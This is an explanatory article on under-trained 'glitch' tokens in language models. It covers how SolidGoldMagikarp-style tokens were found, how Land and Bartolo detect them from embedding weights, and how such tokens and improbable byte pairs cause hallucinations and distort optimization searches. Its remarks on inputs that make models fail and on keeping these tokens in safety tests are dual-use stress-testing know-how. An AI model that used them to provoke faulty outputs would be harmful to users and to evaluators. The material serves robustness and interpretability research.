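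They then asked models to repeat the tokens. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT answered "distribute". An older GPT-3 model, asked to repeat " guiActiveUn", sometimes answered "You are a banana." To find all such tokens, they put each of the 50,257 tokens into a similar request and gave the few thousand suspicious ones to ChatGPT in lists of 50. That left 374 problematic tokens, about 0.7% of the vocabulary. Of these, 241 were mostly parts of familiar words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website". The other 133 made the models stall, invent words or insult the user.

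Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the tokenizer was trained on a broader scrape of the web than the model was. Training hardly changes the embedding of a token that is common in the tokenizer's training text but almost absent from the model's. Many of the anomalous tokens look like pieces of text from online shops, game logs and Reddit threads, and readers of the post traced several to usernames. One reader counted 99 GPT-2 tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data.

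Anomalous tokens lie near the average embedding in GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's vocabulary, but in GPT-2 XL they tend to be as far from it as possible. A reader's explanation is that GPT-2 uses the same table to look up embeddings and to score the next token. A token that never occurs is never the right prediction, so training keeps pushing its row away from the outputs. GPT-J has separate tables, so the input row of a token that never occurs is not pushed in this way.

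A later post, *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random*, partly explains why models can't repeat some of these tokens. The score for a next token is a dot product with that token's vector. This is always highest at an outer point of the cloud of token vectors, so a token inside the cloud can never have the top score. The explanation applies only if the model uses these same vectors to score its output.

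### Detecting under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo turned these observations into a three-stage test that doesn't require asking a model about every token. In the first stage, they decode and re-encode each token by itself and set aside partial characters and unreachable tokens.

Second, they rank the remaining tokens by a number computed from the weights. If the model has separate tables, they use the length of the input embedding. Training often includes weight decay, which shrinks weights a little at each step, so the embedding of a token that never occurs drifts towards zero. If the model has one shared table, they take tokens known to be unused and average their rows to get a reference vector u. They then compute

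1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

for each row e. A small value means that training pushed the token in the same direction as the unused ones.

Third, they test the 2% of tokens ranked most suspicious, using prompts that would make a model repeat an ordinary token. They count a token as confirmed if its probability never reaches 1% on any of these prompts. On OLMo v1.7, an open model with public training data, the ranking followed how often each token occurred in training across ten orders of magnitude. Testing every token in that model confirmed 191, and more than nine in ten of these were in the top 2%.

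| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B, GPT-2's tokenizer | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 14 | 0.03% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B, nearly the same tokenizer as Pythia | 50,280 | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
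| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

Pythia and OLMo give the clearest evidence about the cause of anomalous tokens. They are similar in size and have almost the same vocabulary. Pythia was trained on the Pile, the same text its tokenizer was trained on, while OLMo was trained on different data and has 13 times as many confirmed anomalous tokens. The counts also depend on factors other than the data, since Gemma 7B has 800 confirmed tokens and Gemma 2B has 3,161, although they share a vocabulary.

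A single document can put a token into the vocabulary if it repeats a string often enough. Land and Bartolo used StarCoder2's public tokenizer data to trace "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for a Swiss German dialect, to one file of word-game solutions. Byte-pair encoding also leaves fragments of longer strings in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary includes " TheNitrome", which nearly always occurs as part of " TheNitromeFan". The pieces " increa" and " maneu", which repeatedly appeared at the start of strings found for Gemma, look like fragments of this kind.

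*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) uses rare tokens to test whether a given dataset was part of a tokenizer's training text. Deleting the rare tokens makes the dataset harder to detect, but the way the remaining tokens split the text can still reveal it.

Newer tokenizers still had under-trained tokens when Land and Bartolo wrote their paper. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed to repeat many such tokens, and GPT-4o's new tokenizer had others, including phrases that apparently came from Chinese advertisements. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) still describes these tokens as seldom identified.

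### Improbable pairs

Two tokens can cause errors together even if their combined text re-encodes to the same tokens. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (2024) studies tokens with stray bytes, which need a neighbouring token to complete a character. Models often hallucinated when given pairs of these tokens that they would hardly ever see in training. Hallucinations in Llama 3.1 fell by 93% when the same phrases were tokenized differently, so the original tokenization must have caused the problem.

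A round-trip filter doesn't remove these pairs, because the tokenizer does produce them. Filtering out a list of under-trained tokens may not help either, because the problem comes from the combination. Banning non-ASCII tokens removes the pairs, but it also excludes most of the world's writing systems.

### Why a search lands on anomalous tokens

Projecting a continuous vector to the nearest token embedding is one way a search can end up with an anomalous token. A vector that blends many tokens lies near the middle of the embedding cloud. In GPT-J, the under-trained tokens are also there, so the projection returns one of them.

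Token swaps are ranked using the dot product e_new · g from the swap estimate. In a model that shares one table for input and output embeddings, under-trained embeddings point in similar directions, so many of them rank higher together if the gradient points the opposite way. In a model with separate tables, under-trained input embeddings are often close to zero, and so is the dot product. These tokens then rank near the middle, and swapping one in is nearly the same as replacing the old token's embedding with zero.

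This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 2 has separate tables and Land and Bartolo note that several of its under-trained tokens had appeared in earlier work on steering model outputs. The exact tests may have favoured these tokens because a token the model never learned to process can disrupt its computation more than an ordinary word can.

Sometimes the target determines which tokens the search must use. One reader of Rumbelow and Watkins's post searched for changes to a paragraph that would make GPT-2 output " SolidGoldMagikarp". Changing 10% of the tokens raised its probability above 99%, but only by inserting the same token wherever possible. With a penalty on repeating that token, the search never succeeded.

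Researchers can conclude less from a search result that contains an anomalous token. If " SolidGoldMagikarp" activates a latent strongly, the cause may be the token's almost untrained embedding rather than the concept the latent tracks. The string may also fail on another model with the same vocabulary. Land and Bartolo confirmed the token as anomalous in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. The behaviour can also change within a single service, as when OpenAI apparently patched it in ChatGPT in February 2023.

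The difficulty in prompt recovery is different, because some tokens may be hard to tell apart. In GPT-J, the ten tokens nearest to the average embedding all lie within 0.0632 of it, so any two of them are at most 0.127 apart. Swapping one for another barely changes the model's input and may produce nearly identical hidden states, so a search with a loose tolerance could accept the wrong token.

The round-trip filter keeps these tokens, because typing " SolidGoldMagikarp" with its leading space produces exactly that token. A search therefore needs a separate exclusion list, which Land and Bartolo's method can generate once for each model. The open-source tool Vauban has an option to exclude such tokens, and its documentation page *Tokenizer Embedding Analysis* explains that a glitch token makes the model produce noise and wastes the optimization step. For work on interpreting a latent, the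 exclusion removes around 1% of the vocabulary or less in most models. A safety test, however, should keep the tokens, since users can type them.
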